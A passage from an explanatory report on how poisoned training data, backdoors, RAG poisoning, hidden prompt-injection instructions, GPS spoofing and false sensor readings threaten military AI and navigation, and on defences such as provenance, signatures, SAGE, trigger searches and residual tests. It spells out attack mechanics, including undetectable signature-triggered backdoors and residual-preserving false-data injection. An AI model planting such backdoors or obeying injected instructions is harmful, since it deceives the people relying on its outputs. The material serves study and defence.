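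The gibberish produced in the main experiment is much less dangerous than a plausible lie. An intelligence officer who received a page of it would know at once that something had failed, although losing the system in the middle of an operation could still do harm. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier work found more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, harder to plant, and that it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for them. The study tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models are almost certainly much bigger, so it does not support the claim by ExecutiveGov, a US news site on government contracting, that 250 documents suffice for a model "of any size".

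Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from initial training survive the fine-tuning that commercial models then go through. They also put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could. Anthropic considers this step harder for attackers than writing enough poisoned documents, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

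### AutoDetect and the military vehicles

Results from text don't necessarily carry over to images. In *AutoDetect* (2025), Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested poisoning on pictures of military vehicles. They found too few suitable public pictures, so they assembled their own collection of 1,456, with 2,438 marked objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and tanks.

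Their attack put a small colourful patch in the top left corner of some training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck". They trained two object detectors on the altered dataset, the older YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10. An attack succeeded if the detector labelled a different object as a military truck when the patch was present. They also measured ordinary performance by the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and is high only if a detector finds most objects and usually identifies them correctly. The ranges below cover nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across.

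| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | 94 | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77–86 | 17–29% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62–75 | 35–52% |
| YOLOv10 | None | 95 | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 88–92 | 5–10% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 80–86 | 17–39% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 65–77 | 37–50% |

The attack achieves little for an attacker who has to corrupt 20% to 40% of the images, and at the higher rates the detector gets so much worse that ordinary testing should expose the problem. The patch may not have caused the errors. A proper backdoor would produce them only when the patch is present, but detectors often mistook objects for military trucks at least as frequently in clean images as in patched ones. This suggests that they had mainly learned from the wrong labels.

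Liezenga and colleagues conclude that poisoning attacks on object detectors are underdeveloped, but warn that clean-label attacks on simpler classifiers already need far less poisoned data. If someone adapts those attacks to object detectors, the danger will be much greater.

To find poisoned images, the team built AutoDetect around an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar scenes well and strange patches badly. The method has four steps:

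1. Train the autoencoder on a large public collection of everyday photographs.
2. Run it on a small set of images known to be clean, and record the rebuilding error in every square of 25 by 25 pixels.
3. Run it on a suspect image and find the square with the largest error.
4. Flag the image if that error exceeds a chosen cut-off, such as the level that 95% of the clean squares stay below.

Given one patched and one clean image from the military collection, AutoDetect rated the patched one as more suspicious 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On two collections of everyday photographs, the figure was about 97%. AutoDetect needed only 99 clean military images, which a person could check in an afternoon. It uses no information about the detector that will be trained on the images, and measures only how poorly an image fits those its autoencoder was trained on.

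AutoDetect works best when the patch is as large as the squares it examines. For patches 10 pixels across in everyday photographs, the score fell to 50%, and reducing the squares to the same size raised it only to 63%. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches could poison a model, but in their tests the most successful attack on YOLOv10 at a 30% poisoning rate used a 10-pixel patch. The wrong labels may also have caused that result, so it is hard to tell whether the patches AutoDetect misses can poison a model.

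Half of the images in the detection test contained a patch. In practice, poisoned images would be much rarer, so most alarms would be false. If 250 of 100,000 images contained a patch, a detector that caught 95% of them and flagged 5% of the clean images would leave people about 5,200 images to review, which is still much less work than checking all 100,000.

The collection is small and consists mostly of images taken from the ground, while many military systems use images taken from the air. The team added the patches digitally and did not test printed ones. They also did not test whether retraining a detector without the flagged images would stop the attack.

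### How an attacker could get access

The public web is the most open source of training data. Large picture collections are often lists of web addresses, and developers download whatever is at those addresses at the time. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that someone could have bought expired web domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million pictures in that public collection. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by the researchers behind that demonstration that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which is far more than 250 documents.

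Contractors are a narrower route for poisoned data. Developers often buy fine-tuning examples from outside companies, and Souly and colleagues note that an enemy could place people in those companies, though researchers have studied this less. A project with as many suppliers as Maven may require an army to trust a great many outside employees.

Poisoning is harder to find in a pretrained model, because a developer can check every photograph they add and still inherit a backdoor from the model's original training data, which they have never seen. Liezenga and colleagues report that military developers are adopting public datasets and ready-made models because building a system without them takes very long and is sometimes impossible.

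A language model can also read contaminated documents while it is in use. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a store of documents for passages related to a question and gives them to the model with the question. A false document in the store can change the answer without changing the model itself. Deleting the document removes the problem, so it is much easier to fix than a backdoor.

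In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested such an attack on a civilian system that uses a language model to detect network intrusions. The system looks up records of earlier traffic that resemble the new traffic. The attacker plants records of real attacks labelled "benign". Because their contents still resemble an attack, the search ranks them near the top whenever a similar attack occurs.

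Apurba and colleagues' main defence compares each record with the typical record of every category. If a record labelled "benign" looks more like an attack, the software moves it down the ranking. The defence fully restored the system's normal performance when 1% of the store was poisoned, but only 57% of it when 30% was poisoned. Normal performance was already poor, and a conventional classifier scored more than twice as well on the same questions.

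The attacker can also hide an instruction in a document, telling the model to give a particular answer. The hidden instruction changed the classification in 35% to 55% of cases when the model read one document, but in at most 2.4% when it read several. Reading several documents helps if the attacker controls only one of them.

Propagandists seem to have tried something like this on public chatbots. ExecutiveGov cites an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that made a coordinated attempt to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. It adds that the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found popular chatbots citing websites linked to the network. These citations are evidence of influence on chatbots, but they don't establish that the pages altered any model during training, since a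 chatbot can cite a page it has just looked up. Neither finding concerns a military system, but the Pentagon gives its staff commercial language models through GenAI.mil, so the same pages could reach those models.

Krohley (2025), in *Anchoring Intelligence*, argues that the US military relies increasingly on open sources such as social media and online news to understand civilian populations, while AI agents are filling these sources with invented people, articles and satellite images. He recommends using AI to detect the fakes and having soldiers and researchers on the ground supply regular, structured reports. These reports would provide evidence independent of the internet because they would come from people who had visited the places described.

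Krohley, ExecutiveGov and Liezenga and colleagues all warn that an enemy could poison military AI, but none names a confirmed case. One may have been reported elsewhere or kept secret, since an army that found a backdoor in a targeting system would have good reason not to announce it. Backdoors that no one has found would also go unreported.

### Provenance, hashes and signatures

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its partners issued *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use. The partners included the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025). The three main risks the guidance covers are weaknesses in the data supply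 chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (a gradual form of distribution shift), according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies and owners of national security systems to review the guidance but does not oblige them to follow it.

The NSA's recommendations for securing AI data include digital signatures, provenance records and trusted computing infrastructure, according to CDO Magazine's *NSA Releases AI Data Security Guidelines for Defense and Critical Systems* (2025). A provenance record for a photograph might show who took it, who labelled it, and who has changed the file since. If investigators later discover that one contractor's labels are false, they can use these records to find everything that contractor supplied. Without them, they may have to throw away the whole collection.

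A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents, and it helps to detect changes to the file. Changing a single label produces a completely different hash. If the compiler of a picture list records each picture's hash, developers can later tell whether a picture has been replaced, for example by someone who bought an expired domain. An attacker who can alter both the picture and the list of hashes can still pass the check.

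A digital signature makes the hash much harder to replace:

1. The supplier calculates the file's hash.
2. He uses a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature for that hash.
3. The recipient calculates the hash again from the file he received.
4. He uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches it.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the data in it are true. If an annotator labels a water truck as a launcher and his employer signs the collection, the collection will pass every signature check with the wrong label in it. A signature also stays valid when a record becomes outdated. If the Defense Intelligence Agency had signed its entry for the building in Minab, the signature would still have been valid in February 2026, years after the building had become a school.

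Signatures protect data best after collection, for instance between a labelling company and an army's training centre. They help little against clean-label pictures that were poisoned before anyone signed them, or against a bribed employee who is entitled to sign. Most web pages carry no signature identifying their author.

### Filtering, trigger searches and retraining

Since a signed file can still contain poisoned data, developers also need to examine its contents. They can look for unusual statistics, but an attacker can preserve the statistics they are likely to check. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (Mohus, Li and Yang, 2025) shows how to do this for models that generate pictures.

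Suppose a collection has 200 pictures of launchers and 200 of water trucks, with half of each in snow and half in desert. An attacker alters it so that 150 launchers and 50 trucks are in snow, and 50 launchers and 150 trucks are in desert. The totals for launchers, trucks, snow and desert are all still 200, so checks on any one feature find nothing wrong, but the correlation between launchers and snow has risen from 0 to 0.5. Developers could compare features in pairs, but 1,000 features make 499,500 pairs, and an attacker could use a combination of three. Mohus and colleagues tested their attack on pictures of faces and food. Such an attack would matter to an army that generated artificial training pictures because it had too few real ones.

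Another approach is to compare the data with examples that experts have already checked. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, uses verified examples of both clean and poisoned pictures. A network trained on a separate collection turns each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. For a suspect picture i, the software then estimates the probability of poison as

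ĝᵢ = Σ e^(τ × sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σ e^(τ × sᵢⱼ)

Both sums run over the verified pictures j, sᵢⱼ is the similarity between suspect i and picture j (at most 1), gⱼ is 1 if picture j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes the suspect if the result is at least 0.5.

Suppose there are 20 verified clean pictures and two verified poisons, and τ = 13. If the suspect picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all the clean pictures, each poison counts about 49 times as much as each clean picture. The result is 0.83, so SAGE removes the suspect picture. If its similarity to the poisons is only 0.7, the result is 0.27 and SAGE keeps it.

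Han and colleagues used 22 verified pictures in their main test, on the public collection of ten kinds of object that RAND also used. They poisoned 500 of its 50,000 training pictures with three clean-label attacks. On average, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 in every setting and cut the attacks' success rate to 5% or less. Without a defence, the strongest attack succeeded 95% to 100% of the time. SAGE also removed several hundred clean pictures, while one rival method discarded about 20,000 pictures to achieve a similar result against one of the attacks.

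The results for backdoors were weaker. SAGE reduced one attack's success from 91% to 13%, but another's only from 94% to 46%. On a second, more varied image dataset, it found about half of the poisoned images from a clean-label attack without a trigger, though the attack's success still fell from 30% to 10%.

SAGE also needs two known poisoned pictures to start from. If 1% of the collection is poisoned and inspectors recognise every poisoned picture, they will examine about 200 pictures on average to find two. If they miss 86%, as the annotators did, they will examine about 1,400. The method is therefore most useful after investigators have confirmed an attack and want to know its extent. The 250-document attack would be much harder to find this way, because only about one in 620,000 documents would be poisoned if all documents in the largest model's training data were as long as the poisoned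 ones.

An attacker who expected SAGE could make the poisons less alike, so that the verified ones no longer resembled the rest, though each might then be less effective. Han and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it. Many detectors of altered inputs have failed against informed attackers, so it is reasonable to treat SAGE's results as the best case.

Developers who have only the finished model can search it for triggers. For a picture classifier, they can look for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign almost any picture to a given class, and repeat this for every class. If one class requires a much smaller pattern than the others, it may be the target of a backdoor. The search relies on the trigger being small and working on most pictures, but an attacker can choose one that works only on pictures of launchers or only in combination with something else.

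Retraining doesn't require anyone to know the trigger. After planting the language-switching backdoor in Pythia, Souly and colleagues continued training the model on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed depended on how they had arranged the poison earlier, but they had too few cases to explain the pattern. Of two earlier studies they cite on safety training after poisoning, one found that backdoors that make a model output gibberish survived it, and the other found that backdoors survived more often in larger models. Training a new model on clean data is more reliable, but it is expensive and requires knowing which data are clean.

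### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Some backdoors leave no trace that any realistic amount of testing would reveal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this under standard assumptions in cryptography, such as that nobody can forge a digital signature in a reasonable time. Their first construction turns signatures, which protect data elsewhere, into a trigger:

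1. A dishonest trainer builds an accurate model.
2. He adds a step that reads a hidden message and signature from the input, for example from tiny differences in the brightness of its pixels.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model gives its ordinary answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the trainer wants.

Only the trainer has the private key, so only he can produce a picture that sets off the backdoor. A tester would have to forge a signature, which with a modern scheme might take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or some 10²² years at a billion attempts a second. So the model will pass any test that consists of giving it inputs and checking its answers.

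Someone who read the program might notice the extra step. The second construction prevents this, but only for certain learning methods that use randomly generated features. The trainer uses the prescribed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector with the complete model and all its training data still cannot tell it from one trained without tampering. The buyer could prevent the tampering by supplying the random numbers and repeating the training, but few buyers of a large model could afford to.

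In both constructions, the person who trains the model has to plant the backdoor. An outsider who puts 250 documents on the web controls neither the program nor the random numbers, so the proof doesn't apply to his backdoor. The proof is most relevant to an army that buys a finished model from a supplier it does not fully trust. Testing the model on delivery cannot replace trust in the supplier or control over the training.

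A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is possible for some tasks, even without access to the model's code or settings. The methods draw on random self-reducibility, in which the right answer to one question follows from the answers to other, randomly chosen questions.

Suppose the correct rule is to multiply a number by 3, and a backdoored model answers 100 instead of 21 when the input is 7. A user who wants the answer for 7 can pick a random number, say 12, and ask about 19 (7 + 12) and 12 instead. The model answers 57 and 36, and the user subtracts to get 21, the correct answer. An attacker who planted a trigger at 7 cannot know which other numbers the user will pick. Repeating this with several random numbers and taking the most common result protects against an occasional wrong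 answer.

The method works only if the answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for other, random inputs. This is a property of the task itself, so no attacker can change it. Multiplication by 3 has the property because the answer for 19 minus the answer for 12 must equal the answer for 7. There is no known way to calculate whether a photograph shows a water truck from the labels of other random photographs, so the method probably could not clean the recogniser on a drone.

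## Detecting false sensor readings

Most military systems have more than one sensor, so software can compare a doubtful reading with other readings and with what is physically possible. For example, it can reject data that show a tanker sailing at 100 knots or a truck in two streets at once. The software can reject a false reading without identifying its cause, but it needs some information that the fault or the attacker has not also changed.

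### Residuals and thresholds

Suppose three sensors measure a vehicle's distance along a road from a bridge, and all three read 100 metres. The simplest combined estimate is the average. A sensor's residual is its reading minus the value the combined estimate predicts for it, so here every residual is zero. An attacker then changes some of the readings to 130.

| Sensors changed | Readings | Average | Residuals | Majority value |
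|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100, 100, 100 | 100 | 0, 0, 0 | 100 |
| One | 100, 100, 130 | 110 | −10, −10, +20 | 100 |
| Two | 100, 130, 130 | 120 | −20, +10, +10 | 130 |
| Three | 130, 130, 130 | 130 | 0, 0, 0 | 130 |

If the attacker changes one sensor's reading, the residuals show a fault, and the false sensor has the largest residual. If he changes two, the residuals still show a fault, but the only correct sensor has the largest one. A majority vote then picks the false value, and a program that discards the sensor with the largest residual would discard the correct reading. *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) traces this method of discarding sensors through decades of engineering work. If the attacker changes all three, the readings are the same as those from a vehicle that really is at 130.

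Real sensors never agree exactly, so engineers need a threshold for disagreement. The usual test squares the residuals, adds them up, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a limit τ². Engineers set the limit by deciding what probability of a false alarm, α, they can accept. If the sensors' errors are independent and follow the normal bell curve, α depends on the number of readings minus the number of unknown quantities. For three readings of one position, the formula is

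α = e^(−τ²/(2σ²))

where σ is the typical error (standard deviation) of each sensor. With σ at 5 metres and α at 1%, the limit τ² is about 230. Changing one reading to 130 gives a total of 100 + 100 + 400 = 600, which is well above the limit. If the attacker instead changes it to 109, the residuals are −3, −3 and +6, and the total is only 54. The test will usually miss this change, although the estimate is now 3 metres off.

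### Errors that leave the residual unchanged

When the attacker changes all three readings by the same amount, he is using a special case of a method that Liu and colleagues described for electricity grids. A grid's control centre estimates the condition of the whole network from many meters. The readings z depend on the unknown quantities x according to

z = Hx + e

where H is a table of numbers showing how strongly each reading depends on each quantity, and e is the ordinary measurement error. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, and the residual is z − Hx̂. The attacker picks any false change c that he wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The residual test then fails for the following reason:

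1. The readings become z + Hc, which equals H(x + c) + e. The meters would have given exactly these readings if the true state had been x + c.
2. The best-fitting estimate therefore moves from x̂ to x̂ + c.
3. The new residual is (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before.

No threshold can detect the attack, because the attack doesn't change the number that the test compares with the threshold. In the road example, H is a column of three ones and c is 30, so the attacker adds 30 to every reading.

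An attacker does not always have to change every sensor in a system. If three sensors track each of ten vehicles, he can shift one vehicle's apparent position by changing its three readings, and the other 27 readings will remain consistent with the false ones. Power grids have similar weak points because each meter measures only a small part of the network. In simulations of standard test grids, Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who could choose his meters needed to change only four. To introduce a specific error into a specific quantity in the largest grid, he usually needed to change ten of its 1,122 meters.

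The attacker also has to know H, which power companies normally keep secret, and change the readings before the control centre uses them. The simulations used a simplified, linear model of a grid. In a nonlinear system, the attacker would have to change the readings by the difference between those for the false state and those for the true state, so he would also need to know the true state. That might be hard in a power grid, but an enemy usually knows the true positions of his own vehicles.

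In the road example, any nonzero c changes all three readings, so an attacker who cannot reach one of the sensors cannot shift the estimate far without leaving a residual. Protecting one sensor per vehicle is therefore enough to detect a large false shift.

### How many false sensors a system can tolerate

Finding the true value is harder than detecting a fault if nobody knows which sensors to trust. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, give the exact condition for a system that changes over time in a known way. At each step, its new state is A times the old one, and its sensors read C times the state. The attacker controls the same q sensors throughout and can make them read anything. The readings from T steps are enough to recover the true state if and only if, for every nonzero difference d between two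 possible states,

| supp(Cd) ∪ supp(CAd) ∪ … ∪ supp(CA^(T−1)d) | > 2q

For a system to tell the true state from a false one when an attacker controls q sensors, more than 2q sensors must give readings that differ between the two states at some step. If only 2q do, the attacker can make q of them report the false state while the other q report the true one, and the readings don't show which group is correct. The attacker must therefore control fewer than half of the sensors. A system with three or four sensors can tolerate at most one false sensor, and a system with five can tolerate two.

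An honest majority of sensors isn't always enough. Suppose a ship has a satellite receiver, a log that measures its speed and a compass. If the ship were 10 kilometres further east, only the receiver's reading would be different. Correcting one false sensor requires at least three that can distinguish the two positions, so the ship cannot correct a false satellite position even if the log and compass work perfectly. It would need at least two more ways of fixing its position, such as a radar bearing and distance to a charted headland and a sighting of the stars. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost all linear systems can tolerate the maximum number of false sensors, but "almost all" refers to systems whose numbers are in effect chosen at random, which is not how engineers design ships.

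The Swedish Maritime Administration recommends that ships in the Baltic have at least two independent ways to determine their position, according to Dagens PS's *Rekordmånga GPS-störningar i Östersjön* (2026). With two, a navigator can see when they disagree but still has to judge which one is wrong.

The condition also assumes that uncompromised sensors have no measurement error. Real sensors have some error, so an attacker can hide small changes within it, as in the reading of 109.

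### False satellite positions at sea

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from how long signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. Jamming masks them with noise so that the receiver can no longer calculate its position, whereas spoofing makes it report a false position as if nothing were wrong.

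In May 2025 the 75,000-ton container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its satellite navigation was spoofed, and it remained stuck for more than five weeks. According to Down To Earth's *When GPS lies at sea*, the ship seemed to its navigators to jump hundreds of miles south and start moving in a new direction. A simple speed check would have rejected that jump but would not have told the crew where the ship was.

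Ships broadcast their positions by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which is compulsory for vessels of more than 300 gross tons and for all passenger ships. AIS repeats whatever position the ship's receiver has calculated, so spoofing leaves traces that outsiders can study. Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026), in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, examined AIS data from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. Their method has four steps:

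1. Predict each ship's next position from its earlier reports, assuming that its speed and direction stay the same for a short time.
2. Mark a report as anomalous if it is more than 5 kilometres from the prediction, implies a speed above 60 knots, or places the ship on land.
3. Record an episode if at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute period are anomalous.
4. Look for places where the episodes of many different ships coincide.

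The distance from the prediction is another residual, but here the laws of motion replace the second and third sensors. The method found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 ships and 31 areas where they recurred. At least 22 of the areas showed strong evidence of spoofing. One was the place in the Red Sea where the MSC Antonia later ran aground, and where the same false pattern was already present in January 2025. The paper is due to appear at a security conference in 2027, according to RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026).

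Raymaker and colleagues also tested the method for false alarms at 22 of the world's busiest ports, none with reported spoofing. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels in the typical port and no more than 1% in any port. Another detector, *SeaSpoofFinder* (2026), flagged events around Amsterdam, Stockholm and Fort Lauderdale that may only have been data errors.

Strict limits keep false alarms rare, but they also let attacks through. Raymaker and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses shifts of less than 5 kilometres, episodes shorter than 30 minutes and interference with a single ship. An error of 2 kilometres could easily put a ship aground in a narrow channel. An attacker can also avoid detection by shifting the reported position slowly. If it moves sideways at one knot, it is 5.6 kilometres off after three hours, but no single residual comes near the limit because each prediction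 starts from the previous false reports.

Which false readings a system catches depends heavily on these limits. *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping* (Haley and Goward, 2026) describes a brief event near Los Angeles on 29 January 2026, when the reported speed of a container ship jumped above 100 knots and that of a tanker above 30. A 60-knot limit would catch the container ship but miss the tanker, even though large commercial ships normally sail well below 30 knots. The 30-minute rule would have excluded both ships because the worst jumps lasted only a few minutes. The US Coast Guard identified a GPS test as the likely cause.

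Jamming and spoofing disrupted the navigation of more than 1,100 commercial ships on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, according to figures from the shipping-intelligence firm Windward cited in *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026). Armed forces interfere with satellite signals to divert drones and missiles, but the interference affects any receiver within range, so it also disrupted these ships, which were not the targets.

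*Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March, ships near the United Arab Emirates appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, though some were stationary. The vessel-tracking service MarineTraffic found that the tracks didn't match the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from a compass, so a single AIS message can contain both a false position and independent evidence against it. A military system that used only the positions would have shown nonexistent traffic entering the strait.

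### Forged ship-tracking reports

A crew can also broadcast false AIS positions while its own satellite receiver works correctly. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that at least 12 sanctioned tankers did this in the Black Sea, apparently to avoid Ukrainian attacks. The ships were hundreds of kilometres from the positions they gave. Six broadcast two positions at once. On 27 August, the tanker Pirop broadcast one position near the Bosporus and another about 800 kilometres away.

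If a ship reports two positions at the same time, at least one must be false, so software can detect the conflict without any other source. Identical coordinates and a repeated time of 08:13 also suggested that the tankers were using the same devices. A more careful forger would avoid both mistakes. Raymaker and colleagues' method looks for interference that affects many ships in an area, so it would set aside a lone tanker with a false position.

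A ship's radio signal can sometimes show that the position it broadcasts is false. In 2022 the Russian tanker Kapitan Schemilkin broadcast that it was circling in Greek waters, according to 24tv.ua's *Подозрительные путешествия "Капитана Щемилкина"*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Satellites sometimes picked up its signal in a different part of the Mediterranean. The crew could enter any coordinates, but they could not change which satellites were within range of the transmitter. Satellite photographs also showed no ship at the reported position, but showed one of the same size at a berth near Malta and later in Northern Cyprus.

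24tv.ua quotes Bjorn Bergman, an analyst who worked on the case, as saying that false tracks are becoming more realistic. A year earlier, Bergman (2021) found simulated tracks of military vessels and warned that they could start an international conflict. The number of forgeries is hard to establish. ExecutiveBiz's *Pole Star Analysts* (2026) reports that the analytics company Pole Star counted 280,123 incidents involving false positions or identities, but Pole Star sells maritime intelligence and benefits from high figures.

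### Signal authentication and replay

Satellite operators can add proof of origin to their broadcasts, much as a supplier can sign a file of training data. Civilian GPS signals generally have no such proof. The US military encrypts its own GPS signals, and the European Union's Galileo system broadcasts authentication data that civilian receivers can check. Galileo's method relies on a delay:

1. The satellite sends its navigation message with a short code, calculated from the message and a secret key.
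2. The receiver stores the message and the code.
3. A little later, the satellite publishes the key.
4. The receiver confirms that the key is genuine, recalculates the code, and compares it with the stored one.

A forger cannot produce the right code in time because the key is still secret when the message is due. The receiver's clock must be roughly right, or the receiver could accept a forged message made with a key that has already been published.

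In a replay attack, an attacker can get around the authentication codes in satellite navigation signals by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them. The codes are still valid because real satellites produced them. If the attacker rebroadcasts all the signals with the same delay, a ship's receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna instead of its own. The attacker can choose other false positions by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount, since each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the apparent distance from a satellite.

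An accurate clock can sometimes reveal that satellite navigation signals have been replayed. Radio waves take about 10 microseconds to travel 3 kilometres, so if the attacker is that far away, the receiver's calculated time will be at least 10 microseconds late. A cheap clock may drift by more than that without anyone noticing. Another check is the direction of the signals, because real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false signals from one place.

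Authenticating AIS messages would not stop a crew from lying about its ship's position, because a signature verifies who sent a report, not whether the report is true. The same limit applies to signed training files.

### Inertial navigation and shared failures

An inertial navigation system measures acceleration and rotation, and calculates how far a craft has moved since its last known position. It receives no radio signals, so a transmitter cannot spoof it. Its weakness is that errors accumulate. If the measured acceleration is too high by a constant amount b, the position error after a time t is roughly

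½ × b × t²

In an inertial navigation system, a constant accelerometer bias of 0.001 metres per second squared causes a position error of 1.8 metres after one minute and 180 metres after ten. The system can therefore easily expose a sudden jump of several kilometres in the reported position, but it is much less useful against a slow drift. A spoofer who moves the false position by 10 centimetres a second shifts it by 60 metres in ten minutes, which is well within the inertial system's own error.

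Many navigation systems use satellite positions to correct their inertial sensors. This normally improves accuracy, but if an attacker shifts the satellite position gradually, the software may treat the growing disagreement as an inertial error and correct for it, so both sources give the same false position.

Sensors can also fail together for simpler reasons. Two receivers on one mast can pick up the same false signal, and two cameras can film the same decoy. Suppose each of three sensors is wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong together only about 3 times in 10,000. If a common cause also corrupts all three once in 1,000 readings, that rises to about 13 times in 10,000, and most of the failures come from the common cause. More accurate sensors of the same type would hardly help. Radar can serve as a backup for satellite navigation, but according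 to Dagens PS, Swedish authorities have observed interference with radar and AIS in the Baltic too.

### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to a fault is to reject the suspect sensor, but this uses up redundancy. If three sensors measure the same thing and the program rejects one, the remaining two cannot tolerate any false reading.

A more cautious response is to keep the sensor but give it less weight. Suppose a satellite receiver gives a position of 130 metres with a typical error of 5, and an inertial system gives 100 with a typical error of 10. The standard method weights each reading by 1/σ², where σ is its typical error, so the combined estimate is 124, with a typical error of about 4.5. If an alarm then makes the software raise the receiver's assumed error to 50 metres, the estimate falls to 101, close to the inertial reading, and its typical error rises to 9.8. Any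 program that uses the estimate has to account for this larger error, for example by not selecting a target in a crowded street.

The software can also hand over to a simpler controller. Engineers often cannot prove that an advanced program will always behave safely, but they may be able to prove it for a basic one that only holds a course and keeps the craft level. A monitor lets the advanced program run while its readings and commands stay within set limits, and switches to the basic controller if they don't. The basic controller must not rely on the suspect sensor, and it must take over while it can still prevent an accident. A ship at 20 knots covers more than 18 kilometres in 30 minutes, so the 30-minute rule that works for mapping spoofing would be far too slow for steering.

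Jens Nielsen, the captain of a cargo ship in the Baltic, used a manual version of this on 29 July 2026. Dagens PS reports that his satellite signal was unreliable for a full day between Gdańsk and Gotland, and the autopilot stopped working. Nielsen steered by hand with a magnetic compass, which he said works but needs a person at the wheel and does not give the ship's position to within a few metres. Some channels in the area are marked only electronically, so a crew without a reliable position cannot see where the channels are.

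The last option is to stop. A supply vehicle can usually park without causing an accident, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and a vehicle that halts under fire becomes an easy target. Not firing is generally the safer choice for a weapon aimed at a building, but an air-defence system that does not fire may let a missile through. Missile-warning centres cannot switch off either, and in 1979 and 1983 officers had to assess false warnings while their systems were still running.

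### False alarms and enemies who cause them

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a system that tests its sensors every second would raise 864 false alarms a day. To reduce this to one every 100 days, engineers would have to raise the limit τ² in the road example from 230 to about 800. A single test would then usually miss the change from 100 to 130, which gave a total of 600.

A better solution is to keep the limit at 230 but have the system act only after five alarms in a row. Random errors will then hardly ever trigger it, and the delay is only a few seconds. This assumes that errors in successive seconds are independent. In practice, a signal reflected from a cliff or building can disturb a receiver for minutes, so false alarms will be more common than calculated.

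False alarms can cause harm even when no vehicle crashes. Newsinfo.ru's *Суда внезапно оказались под подозрением* reports that Alex Fielding, head of the company Privateer, described a tanker whose bank payments were frozen for 45 days because spoofing had moved its reported position from Fujairah to Iran's Kharg Island. The page offers no other evidence for the story. In a military unit, the more likely harm is that operators ignore alarms, as commanders reportedly did with the alerts about old records before the Minab strike.

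An enemy can exploit a residual test by setting it off deliberately. This is easier than evading the test, because he only has to make one reading disagree with the others instead of changing several consistently. Suppose a patrol drone flies home whenever its satellite position fails a check, and needs 40 minutes to return to its post. An enemy who transmits a crude false signal for a few seconds each time the drone comes back can keep it away all day, even though the detector works correctly every time.

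Designers can make interfering with a drone's satellite receiver less rewarding by choosing a fallback that lets the drone continue most of its mission. For example, the drone could continue its patrol on inertial navigation for ten minutes and go home only if the interference lasts longer. It could also resume using the receiver once the satellite readings have agreed with the other sensors for a set time. If that time is too short, an attacker who pauses briefly can get a false signal accepted again, but if it is too long, a few seconds of interference can put the receiver out of use for most of the flight.

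## Whether detection requires self-awareness

A program that tests sensor residuals can detect a false position at sea without any concept of a ship or of itself. This is a reason to doubt the claim that detecting corrupted data requires self-awareness. But "self-awareness" has at least four meanings, and the claim is more plausible for some than for others.

### Four meanings of self-awareness

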